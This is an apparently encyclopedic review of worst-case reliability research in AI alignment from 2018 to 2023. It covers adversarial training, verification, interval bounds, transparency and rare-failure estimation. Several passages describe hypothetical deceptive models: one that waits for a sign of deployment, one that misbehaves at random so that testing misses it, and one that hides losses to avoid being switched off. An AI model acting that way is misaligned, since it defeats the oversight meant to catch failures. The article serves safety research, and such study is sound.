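# Worst-Case Reliability Goals in Empirical Alignment Research, 2018 to 2023

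## Average performance and worst-case reliability

Worst-case reliability is the property that an AI system avoids a specified kind of failure on every input it could receive, including rare and hostile ones. Average-case performance is how well a system does on average over a given distribution of inputs, which is what machine learning researchers ordinarily optimize and report. Between 2018 and 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, made worst-case reliability a goal of their experiments. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, sketched a research program for it in 2018, and Evan Hubinger developed one of its techniques further. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, later tried to build a filter that would never let a story continue with an injury. These researchers used the word *catastrophe* for the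 failure they wanted to rule out, meaning an output that must never occur in deployment. Their experiments used harmless stand-ins for catastrophes, such as a sentence describing an injury.

### Failures that an average conceals

Training a language model means minimizing its expected loss, which is the average over the training distribution of how bad its outputs are. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, this leaves models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs. A failure with a loss of 1,000 that occurs on one input in a hundred million adds only 0.00001 to the average, which is negligible beside an ordinary loss of 1 or 2. If the input never appears in the training data, the failure adds nothing.

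Testing before release tends to miss the same failures because tests are small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each query will produce an average of one harmful output a day if it receives a million queries a day. They also gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, with its most probable words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.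 For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark more than half of the requests as producing harm even if every answer were harmless. The Olmo figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, though the exact shares still depend on its accuracy.

A failure that is rare in training can also become common under conditions that training lacks, such as a new kind of user or an attacker looking for weak spots. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as their reason for caring about probabilities too small to estimate by sampling.

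Alignment researchers also consider a worse case, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Daniel Ziegler, who led the Redwood project, described two ways this could happen in Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The model could wait to misbehave until it sees a clear sign that it is in deployment. If it cannot tell training from deployment, it could instead misbehave at random, so rarely that a failure probably never occurs in training but probably does occur over the much longer period of deployment. Testing on ordinary inputs would not catch a model that waits for a sign, and it would take an enormous number of tests to catch one that misbehaves at random.

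### Two objectives

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $L(\theta, x)$ for the loss. The average-case objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs. The worst-case objective replaces the average with a maximum over the set $X$ of all inputs that the model could meet:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; L(\theta, x).$$

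The second formula does not include $D$, so how often an input occurs does not affect the worst-case loss. If $X$ is wide enough, the worst-case loss reflects a failure even when the failure is rare or the distribution shifts. A model with a small worst-case loss also has a small average loss on every distribution over $X$, because an average never exceeds a maximum. The converse is false, as the one-in-a-hundred-million example shows.

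If a worst-case objective measures only catastrophes, a model can trivially satisfy it by refusing every request. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) therefore defines its goal in terms of both average-case performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure. Redwood uses *high-stakes reliability* to mean avoiding even one catastrophe in deployment while keeping average performance good.

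### Adversarial examples

The first clear evidence that a model can have excellent average performance and terrible worst-case performance came from image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but gives a different label to an *adversarial example*, a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

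Making one takes very little work. The recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds to the image the vector

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the network's loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. One of the networks in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. So a rule of trusting the network only when it is confident would not have helped.

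*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them, usually in repeated rounds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

In the inner maximization, an attacker takes an image $x$ and finds the change $\delta$, from a set $S$ of permitted changes, that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after this attack. In the experiments, $S$ contained every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

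This objective falls between the two above because it takes the worst case over small changes to each image but still averages over the images. It gives a precise guarantee that if the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no permitted attack works. The maximum is difficult to find, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated gradient steps from random starting points. For a handful of test images they tried 100,000 starting points each, and the attacks all ended at similar losses, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search was not missing much, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. Under the strongest attacks, their best networks of 2017 kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. These were record figures, but attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more often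 than not. In the interview, Ziegler contrasted academic results of around 50% with the "nines" of reliability that Redwood wanted (99.9% has three nines and 99.999% has five).

An attacker outside the laboratory has no reason to stay inside $S$. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any input that makes the model fail. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues (2018) observed that training a model against small pixel changes does not protect it against small rotations of the same picture. They proposed a contest on a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously called a bird or a bicycle, and one confident mistake broke a defense. A model could abstain when unsure, but it had to classify 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, which ruled out always abstaining.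 A defense that survived 90 days would win the large prize.

The human judges are needed because unrestricted inputs don't come with a correct label, which matters in all the later experiments. A slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so the original label still applies. With unrestricted inputs, someone has to decide whether each candidate is really a failure, which adds human work to every step of the search. Unrestricted inputs are also the more realistic setting for language models, where any text could lead to a catastrophe.

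### Why sampling is a weak test

The obvious alternative to a clever search is to run the model many times and count failures. Suppose that it fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n \ln(1-p) \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

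because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Medical statisticians know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and gave it as valid for $n$ above 30.

To claim that a model fails less than once in a million outputs, a developer needs to check about three million outputs and find no failures. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of outputs checked, so the developer would need 4.7 million. Parulekar and Liu are interested in probabilities down to one in a billion, which would take three billion outputs with no failures.

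The number of outputs people can check limits how much reliability they can demonstrate. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people closely examining a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, followed by a deployment with hundreds of millions. If 30,000 outputs are checked and none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000. In a deployment of 100 million outputs, that bound still allows 10,000 catastrophes. The bound also assumes that deployment inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. If they don't, it does not apply to deployment, however many outputs were checked.

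### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

A common way to make a system safer is to filter its outputs, as Redwood's injury project did. The filter is a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely each item is to be bad. The developer picks a *threshold*, and the system rejects every item that scores above it. The *false negative rate* is the share of bad items that the classifier passes, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it rejects.

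Suppose that a classifier scores 1,000 sentences from 0 to 1, of which 100 are bad and 900 harmless. With two different thresholds the results might be:

| Threshold | Bad sentences passed | False negative rate | Harmless sentences rejected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 18 of 900 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 1 of 100 | 1% | 225 of 900 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold cut the misses by a factor of ten but also discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences. That loss matters little when the system can draw another sentence, which takes only a little more computing time, but a system that has to answer a particular question may be left without an answer.

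The false negative rate also differs from the rate at which users see bad outputs. At the lower threshold, the filter passes 676 sentences, one of them bad, so about 0.15% of what gets through is bad. When the rule of three is applied to false negatives, only the truly bad sentences count as trials. If the classifier had caught all 100 bad sentences, the upper bound on its false negative rate would still be 3%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would have to catch 3,000 bad sentences without missing any. If one sentence in ten is bad, finding that many would require labeling 30,000 sentences.

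### Low stakes and high stakes

The importance of worst-case reliability depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, used this to divide the alignment problem roughly in two. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such situations, he argued, the main remaining task is to find a good objective, meaning feedback that correctly scores what the system does. If the inputs change, the system does badly until developers retrain it on the new inputs, but this does little harm overall, so nobody has to anticipate the tricky cases.

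The formal version considers $T$ decisions in a row. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from the latest data. The low-stakes goal is to end up within

$$O\big(\rho\, k \sqrt{T}\big)$$

of what a perfectly aligned model would have achieved. Say that each decision is worth at most one unit, the delay is 1,000 decisions and the system makes ten billion decisions. Leaving constants aside, the shortfall is at most 100 million units, or 1% of the ten billion at stake, and the percentage keeps falling as $T$ grows. If one decision can destroy everything, $\rho$ is as large as the whole stake and the bound is worthless.

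Standard theory proves a bound of this kind only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano argued heuristically that something similar should still hold, because whatever keeps training from finding the best model hurts the aligned and the unaligned model alike. He also warned that "low-stakes" does not mean "harmless", because if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

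High-stakes alignment is the part of the alignment problem in which a single act can be disastrous, so retraining afterwards comes too late. Christiano called this part "handling catastrophes" and admitted that he did not quite know how to formulate it. Ziegler and colleagues attempted a definition a year later. They assumed that developers have an oversight process that recognizes a catastrophe in any example they show it, but is too expensive to run on every output in deployment. The open question is whether the trained model can avoid catastrophes without that feedback. Ziegler said in the interview that even perfect feedback does not guarantee this, because a deceptive model could satisfy it throughout training and fail later.

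### Worst-case thinking as a research method

Alignment researchers also use "worst case" in a different sense. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described how he judges ideas on paper. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm, even if he thinks the story is unlikely to come true. This worst case is over unknown facts about the world, such as what neural networks learn and how they generalize, whereas worst-case reliability is over the inputs to a particular model.

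Researchers can use a worst-case method without pursuing worst-case reliability, and vice versa. Christiano applied his worst-case method to the low-stakes problem, where only average behavior matters. Redwood pursued worst-case reliability through ordinary experiments on the models it had.

His case for the method was mostly practical. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is quicker than finding out how it behaves, toy examples become legitimate tests, and a proposal for which nobody can think of a plausible failure has a fair chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding such a proposal at 25–50%. Many people told him that every algorithm must fail under some conditions, and feasibility was among his own biggest worries. Another complaint was that his failure stories involve absurdly simple models, such as one that predicts the world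 by simulating physics at a low level. He replied that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood argued in 2021 that people conflate several different reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is actively optimizing against the developers, as when an unaligned AI searches for a harmful plan that its human reviewers will miss. Another is convenience. Cryptographers can assume that someone reads every message on a channel because a scheme designed for that case also works when nobody does. The objection that a scenario is far-fetched is fair against some of these reasons but not others. It doesn't apply to the cryptographer's reason, which doesn't depend on an eavesdropper being likely. The rarity of harmful plans also offers little reassurance when a capable opponent is looking for them.

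## Christiano's 2018 program for preventing catastrophic failures

In February 2018 Paul Christiano published an essay on techniques for optimizing worst-case performance. He argued that a powerful AI system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anyone can react, so it must never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input or with some small probability. He thought the difficulty of ensuring this was one of the most likely reasons that *prosaic* alignment, meaning the alignment of systems built with existing machine learning methods, might turn out to be impossible if the facts about those methods were also unfavorable. He spent most of the essay explaining why he was hopeful anyway. He claimed no new ideas and described himself as an outsider to the areas he discussed, which were adversarial training, verification and transparency.

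### Malign and benign failures

Christiano distinguished *benign* failures from *malign* ones and aimed to rule out only the malign ones in the worst case. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly, perhaps erratically or to an attacker's advantage. An example is a trading program that crashes on a leap day. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended, as when a trading program hides its losses so that its supervisors won't switch it off. Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities, which are dangerous when the stakes are high but do not systematically work against human values. He thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable on every input.

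Much of his optimism depends on this narrowing. In a discussion with critics, he explained that a system can keep a very wide margin around anything irreversible, so it does not need to judge every borderline case correctly. He hoped that keeping this margin would not be much harder than doing the task without it.

Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two sorts of failure is not always clear. If a system searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction of what people want, and that prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favor plans that exploit the error, so incompetence ends up working against people. He proposed aiming for *corrigible* systems, which accept correction and leave people in control, though he called this hope highly speculative. One critic objected that avoiding catastrophe cannot be a separate, bounded part of a large task such as preventing a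 nuclear war, because many small decisions that are wrong in the same way can add up to a disaster. Christiano granted that his approach could not cover every case and said he wanted to rule out one class of failures.

### An overseer stronger than the model

Any such program needs someone who can recognize a catastrophe. Christiano had described how this could work in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript to an *oracle*, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who judges whether it is catastrophic. There is no time to consult the oracle during deployment. Developers can also show the oracle invented transcripts, so this training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

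A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Without the plausibility requirement, the environment could force a catastrophe whatever the agent did. A commenter pointed out that the requirement narrows the goal from avoiding all catastrophes to avoiding those an agent could have foreseen.

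A human oracle is adequate for weak systems, but a stronger system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training, and hoped to get one by *amplification*. The overseer splits a hard question into parts, calls copies of a model many times to answer them, and combines the answers. It then trains the next model, whose copies form the next overseer. He suspected that safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined overseeing models much smarter than the overseer.

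The overseer is built from trained models, which perform well only on average. A commenter worried that the overseer might find the flaws in most models it examined but miss them in the one that mattered. Christiano replied that roughly half of its training tasks would be attempts to check the current model, repeated as that model changed, so an overseer that kept missing the current model's flaws would perform badly on average. When the commenter pressed him on the steps at which the overseer might still fail, he suggested freezing a model that looks safe and checking it for much longer. He did not claim to have a fallback if no overseer can do the checking.

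### Adversarial training

If calls to the oracle cost nothing, the problem would be easy. Before each episode, developers would search all possible inputs for one that makes the agent act catastrophically, train the agent on it and repeat until no such input remained. Christiano noted that this process converges if the learning algorithm is competent, but the number of inputs to search is exponentially large. The practical version in *Learning with catastrophes* replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary that plays the part of the environment:

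1. The agent and the adversary play up to $N$ games before each real episode.
2. If the adversary produces a catastrophic transcript in any game, developers add it to the training data and start the count again.
3. When the adversary has failed $N$ times in a row, the agent proceeds to the real episode.

Christiano gave more detail in a post on *red teams*, a security term for groups that look for ways to attack their own side. Even in 2016, he did not think the method could work alone.

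His 2018 essay illustrates the main problem by supposing that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so a year of searching turns up 24 failures. A thousand times as much computing would add only ten more. If the system is then used on a scale a million times that of the original search, deployment will expose about 20 failures that the developers never saw. The doubling is an assumption that nobody had measured, but the argument depends only on failures getting steadily harder to find and on deployment being much larger in scale than the developers' search.

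Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier, and he listed several ways:

- Researchers could use tools for inspecting a network's internal workings to direct the search.
- They could count it as a success when the adversary gets the model to think in a way that might lead to catastrophe under other conditions, even if the model does nothing wrong.
- They could let the adversary set some of the model's internal values directly. It would then need limits, because an adversary with full control can make any model fail.
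- They could simplify the model's inputs so that the adversary can fake them more convincingly.
- They could strengthen the adversary by amplification.

Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training later built on the second and third of these, using *pseudo-inputs*, which describe a class of inputs without producing one.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the essay, doubted that any of this would produce guarantees, because the adversary has to find every way the agent could fail and missing just one could allow a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know that it had. Christiano discussed verification and transparency in his replies but did not rebut this point. The objection is serious because the program was supposed to provide a good argument that no catastrophic input remains, and an adversary's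 failure to find one is weak evidence of that.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at similar methods the same year. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), they proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's feedback to score behavior. People would review the failures the agents found and add them to the training data. They warned that even if this worked, it might require more human feedback than anyone could afford.

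### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Christiano also helped design a public test of adversarial search, the bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced it that September in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* and said the aim was zero confident errors. Attackers could take new photographs, render images with 3D software or generate them with another model.

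The rules helped defenders by limiting which images counted. The bird or bicycle had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture, and at least three people had to be certain of the label. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the defender's code and trained network, because the organizers wanted models that made no mistakes, not just models whose mistakes were hard to find. Half of the prize money was for the winning defense, and the rest was for people who broke defenses.

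A warm-up came first, with three fixed attacks: 1,000 images with small pixel changes, 1,000 with rotations and shifts, and 100 from an attack that uses only the network's decisions. On the leaderboard of Brown and colleagues, all scores allow the network to abstain on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network scored 100% on clean images but only 1.6% on the images with small pixel changes. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on every attack.

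The organizers knew, though, that fixed attacks are a weak test. They had published a sham defense that adds random noise to each image and rounds the network's outputs to 0 or 1. It stopped both of the attacks that make small changes to the image, but it made the network no more reliable, because it only hides the information those attacks use. They planned the open contest as the real test. In April 2020 they were still verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch, according to a status notice preserved by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. Brown and colleagues last changed the code on 17 September 2020, according to a record updated in December 2025. They apparently never opened the full contest, so it produced no evidence about whether a defense can survive unrestricted attacks, even on an easy task.

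### Verification

*Verifying* a model means proving that no input makes it behave badly. Christiano saw two obstacles. The first is complexity, since proving anything about a large network is extremely hard. He thought this might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and the model satisfies the property being proved by a wide margin.

The other obstacle is specification, because a proof requires an exact statement of what the model must not do, and nobody can write one for "catastrophe". Christiano suggested three approaches but considered none of them satisfactory alone. Developers could train a slow, careful model of the overseer and use it as the specification for a fast model. They could start from a simple overseer that they trust and build up by amplification, verifying each new model against the previous overseer. Or they could do without a conventional specification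 by changing what the adversary may do.

This last suggestion starts from the observation that verification and adversarial search are two sides of one problem. The adversary looks for a single bad input. The direct proof that none exists is a list of every input with the model's acceptable response, and that list is exponentially long. The proof becomes much shorter if the adversary may also use "attacks" that correspond to no real input. If $X$ is the set of real inputs, $\tilde X$ a larger and simpler set that contains it, and $C$ a score of how bad the model's behavior is, then

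$$\max_{x \in X} C(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \tilde X} C(x).$$

If nothing in $\tilde X$ scores above the limit, nothing in $X$ does either. This method can raise false alarms, because the worst point in $\tilde X$ may be one that could never occur. Christiano hoped to apply the same enlargement to a learned catastrophe-checker, though he left open the statistical question of what an adversary's failure would then prove.

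Shah considered the lack of a specification a deal-breaker unless other methods could supply one. He added that verification techniques usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas a model of the overseer would be slow. Christiano answered that it would be only somewhat slower than the model under test, so verification should require only somewhat more computation. Shah then said that his real worry was the number of queries. A guarantee for every input might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the gap would widen as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that this need not happen if the property is easy and the task is hard, for example if every model has a close neighbor with the property while the task takes up nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that this was not a clear obstacle.

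Leike and colleagues also listed formal verification as a way to establish trust in an agent, along with testing and interpretability (roughly what Christiano called transparency). They hoped for *safety certificates*, such as a score on a secret test or a machine-checkable proof, that would convince a third party. Researchers had by then verified networks with over a million parameters, which Leike and colleagues took as a sign that it might soon be possible to verify agents of practical size. But they noted that a proof against a learned specification is only as good as the specification, and a model trained to pass may exploit its loopholes.

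### Proof by interval bounds

Another DeepMind group trained networks for verification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to prove that no small change to an image would alter a network's answer. One of their examples shows why a failed attack does not prove this. A standard gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to fool a small handwritten-digit classifier, which still classified the image as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

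*Interval bound propagation* follows a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Each value entering a layer has a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $r$. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the new midpoints and radii are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The midpoints are 0.5 and 0.3, and both radii are 0.1. The first layer computes $u = x_1 - x_2$ and $v = 2x_1 - x_2$. The midpoint of $u$ is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ and its radius is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, so $u$ lies between 0 and 0.4. By the same calculation, $v$ lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The network then sets negative values to zero, which changes nothing here.

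Now let the network be correct whenever $m = v - u - 0.2$ is positive. The interval for $m$ has midpoint 0.3 and radius 0.5, so it runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and the proof fails. The network is still safe, because substituting the formulas for $u$ and $v$ gives $m = x_1 - 0.2$, which is never below 0.2. The lower bound of −0.2 comes from the point $u = 0.4$, $v = 0.4$, which lies inside the box of intervals. No permitted image produces that point, because $u$ reaches 0.4 only when $v$ is 1.0. This is the simplest form of the enlarged set of attacks from Christiano's essay, in which the adversary may combine any values inside the box at each layer.

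Gowal and colleagues found that networks can learn to avoid such false alarms. Their training loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $z$ is the network's scores on the unaltered image and $y$ the correct label. The scores $\hat z$ are the worst that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training starts at $\kappa = 1$, which ignores the intervals, and moves gradually to $\kappa = \tfrac12$ while the permitted change grows from zero. The bounds cost about as much as two more passes through the network.

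In the table, an image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it or no proof covers it. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Previous best verified error | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | none | 93.87% |

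The bounds had become tight on most of these. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone gave an error of 68.44%, close to the 67.96% from an exact solver that needed far more computation. But the provable networks were much less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the provable network misclassified 84.04% of them, compared with 48.84% for a network with standard training. An adversarially trained network without any proof was wrong on 70.03% of the images under attack, compared with 90.88% for the provable one, so a user who cared only about surviving known attacks would have chosen the network without a proof.

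These losses do not refute Christiano's hope for easy properties, since classifying every altered image correctly is at least as hard as the original task. He guessed that doing so simply takes a larger network and more data. Avoiding catastrophes might be easier, but image experiments cannot show whether it is.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Interval bounds are still central to the field. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the leading methods combine them with adversarial training. Oddly, training with tighter bounds consistently produces worse networks, probably because it makes the optimization harder. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the time it needs can grow exponentially with network size.

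The test problems have barely changed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still compares methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255 and 8/255. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a new verifier certified 39.5% of 200 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, for a network that classified 54% of them correctly without any attack. Verification averaged about five minutes per image in the CIFAR-10 experiments. An attack succeeded on every image without a certificate, so a better verifier would not have raised the 39.5%. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified about 50% at the same size of change, using a network they trained for certification.

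Higher figures exist under easier conditions. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the state of the art on CIFAR-10 as 78.1%, for changes of size 0.141. This size appears to be the Euclidean length of the change over the whole image, which would make it smaller than the 0.22 produced by altering each of the 3,072 color values by 1/255. Network size may be less of a barrier than it was, since *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work on certified networks with a billion parameters.

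All these certificates concern small changes to an image, and language models have no obvious equivalent. A harmful answer is unacceptable for any input, so there is no small set of permitted changes to prove anything about. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that there is little hope of principled defenses for these models, because neither the harm nor the set of attacks has a formal definition. They describe even robustness to small changes as largely unsolved. Shah's objection about specification has therefore held up better than his worry about cost. Christiano proposed to avoid the specification problem by verifying against a learned model of the overseer. This differs from certifying image classifiers, so results on those classifiers are little evidence of whether it would work.

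### Transparency

Christiano's third route was to look inside the model and work out its reasoning. He illustrated it with aliens who use human evolution to breed a mathematician. The aliens set people problems, and after a few generations of selection everyone solves every problem faithfully. Judging by behavior alone, the aliens would expect this to continue. If they could read minds, they might find that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

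Christiano argued that malign failures should be easier to detect this way than benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligence, such as the ability to plan or to predict what people will do. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, improves a part of the network only if that part affects performance on the training data, so a part that never does anything in training cannot become intelligent. Whatever intelligence a malign failure uses must therefore also be active in training, and researchers can study it on ordinary data without first guessing the input that would set off the failure.

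Shah took this to assume that models generalize poorly beyond their training data, and he was not confident that they do. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said a model may behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs, but the parts responsible for that behavior must have had some use in training. Shah accepted the clarification.

The argument is convincing for general abilities but weaker for whatever makes a model use them against people. A check for some sign of deployment can be tiny and needs no intelligence. Christiano thought that a model that would fail under certain conditions must in some sense be testing for those conditions during training. That is plausible for a model with a built-in check, which would run on every input and return a negative result throughout training. But a model without such a check could meet a new situation, reason that misbehaving would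 now serve its goals, and act on that conclusion, much as the mathematicians would if they found a door unlocked. Researchers would see planning on the training data, as they would in any capable model, and would have to identify the model's goals to know what the planning was for. Christiano called the argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

Shah's remaining objection was that nobody can guarantee that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Amplification was meant to help here too, by keeping the overseer smarter than the model it inspects. Christiano also warned that many rounds of the natural response to a revealed failure, constructing similar examples and training on them, might remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. He wrote that developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat a single potential catastrophic failure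 as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

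## Measuring failures too rare to find by sampling

Adversarial training needs failures to train on, and a fairly reliable model produces very few. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early DeepMind experiment on rare catastrophic failures, looked for ways to find a trained agent's failures and estimate how often it fails without running it millions of times. Its motivating example is a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least that many miles of random test drives to show that the car is safe enough to release.

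### Simulated cars and humanoids

In the driving task, an agent steers a simulated racing car around a new track each episode, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophe. In the humanoid task, the agent has to keep a jointed body standing. Each episode starts from a different pose, and the catastrophe is a fall, defined as the head dropping below 0.7 meters. The simulator detects both failures automatically, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest needed human judges. The adversary can choose only the track or the starting pose, and only from those the environment would ordinarily generate.

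Uesato and colleagues first made the agents fairly reliable. Training the driving agent on sharper turns than it would meet in the test cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. The median of the five driving agents they tested still crashed about once in 1,000 episodes. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after nearly 300,000 episodes of training. Testing from random starting poses would take over 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is longer than the training took.

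### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To speed up testing, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. The predictor needs almost no computation compared with the simulation, so a tester can use it to screen thousands of starting conditions. But the fully trained humanoid agent falls only two or three times in 300,000 episodes, far too few failures to train a predictor. They instead used records from the agent's own training, when it failed much more often. Each record contained the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.

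This works if the same situations are difficult for weak and strong versions of the agent. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the starting condition and $h$ is the general unreliability of version $\theta$. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many examples for learning $g$. The predictor may still get $h$ badly wrong for the final version. This does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number does not change which starting conditions look most dangerous.

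To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on whichever has the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new draw until the agent fails. The new draws vary the conditions tested, in case the predictor is wrong about the one it rates riskiest.

| Median number of episodes | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find one crash (driving) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
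| To find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

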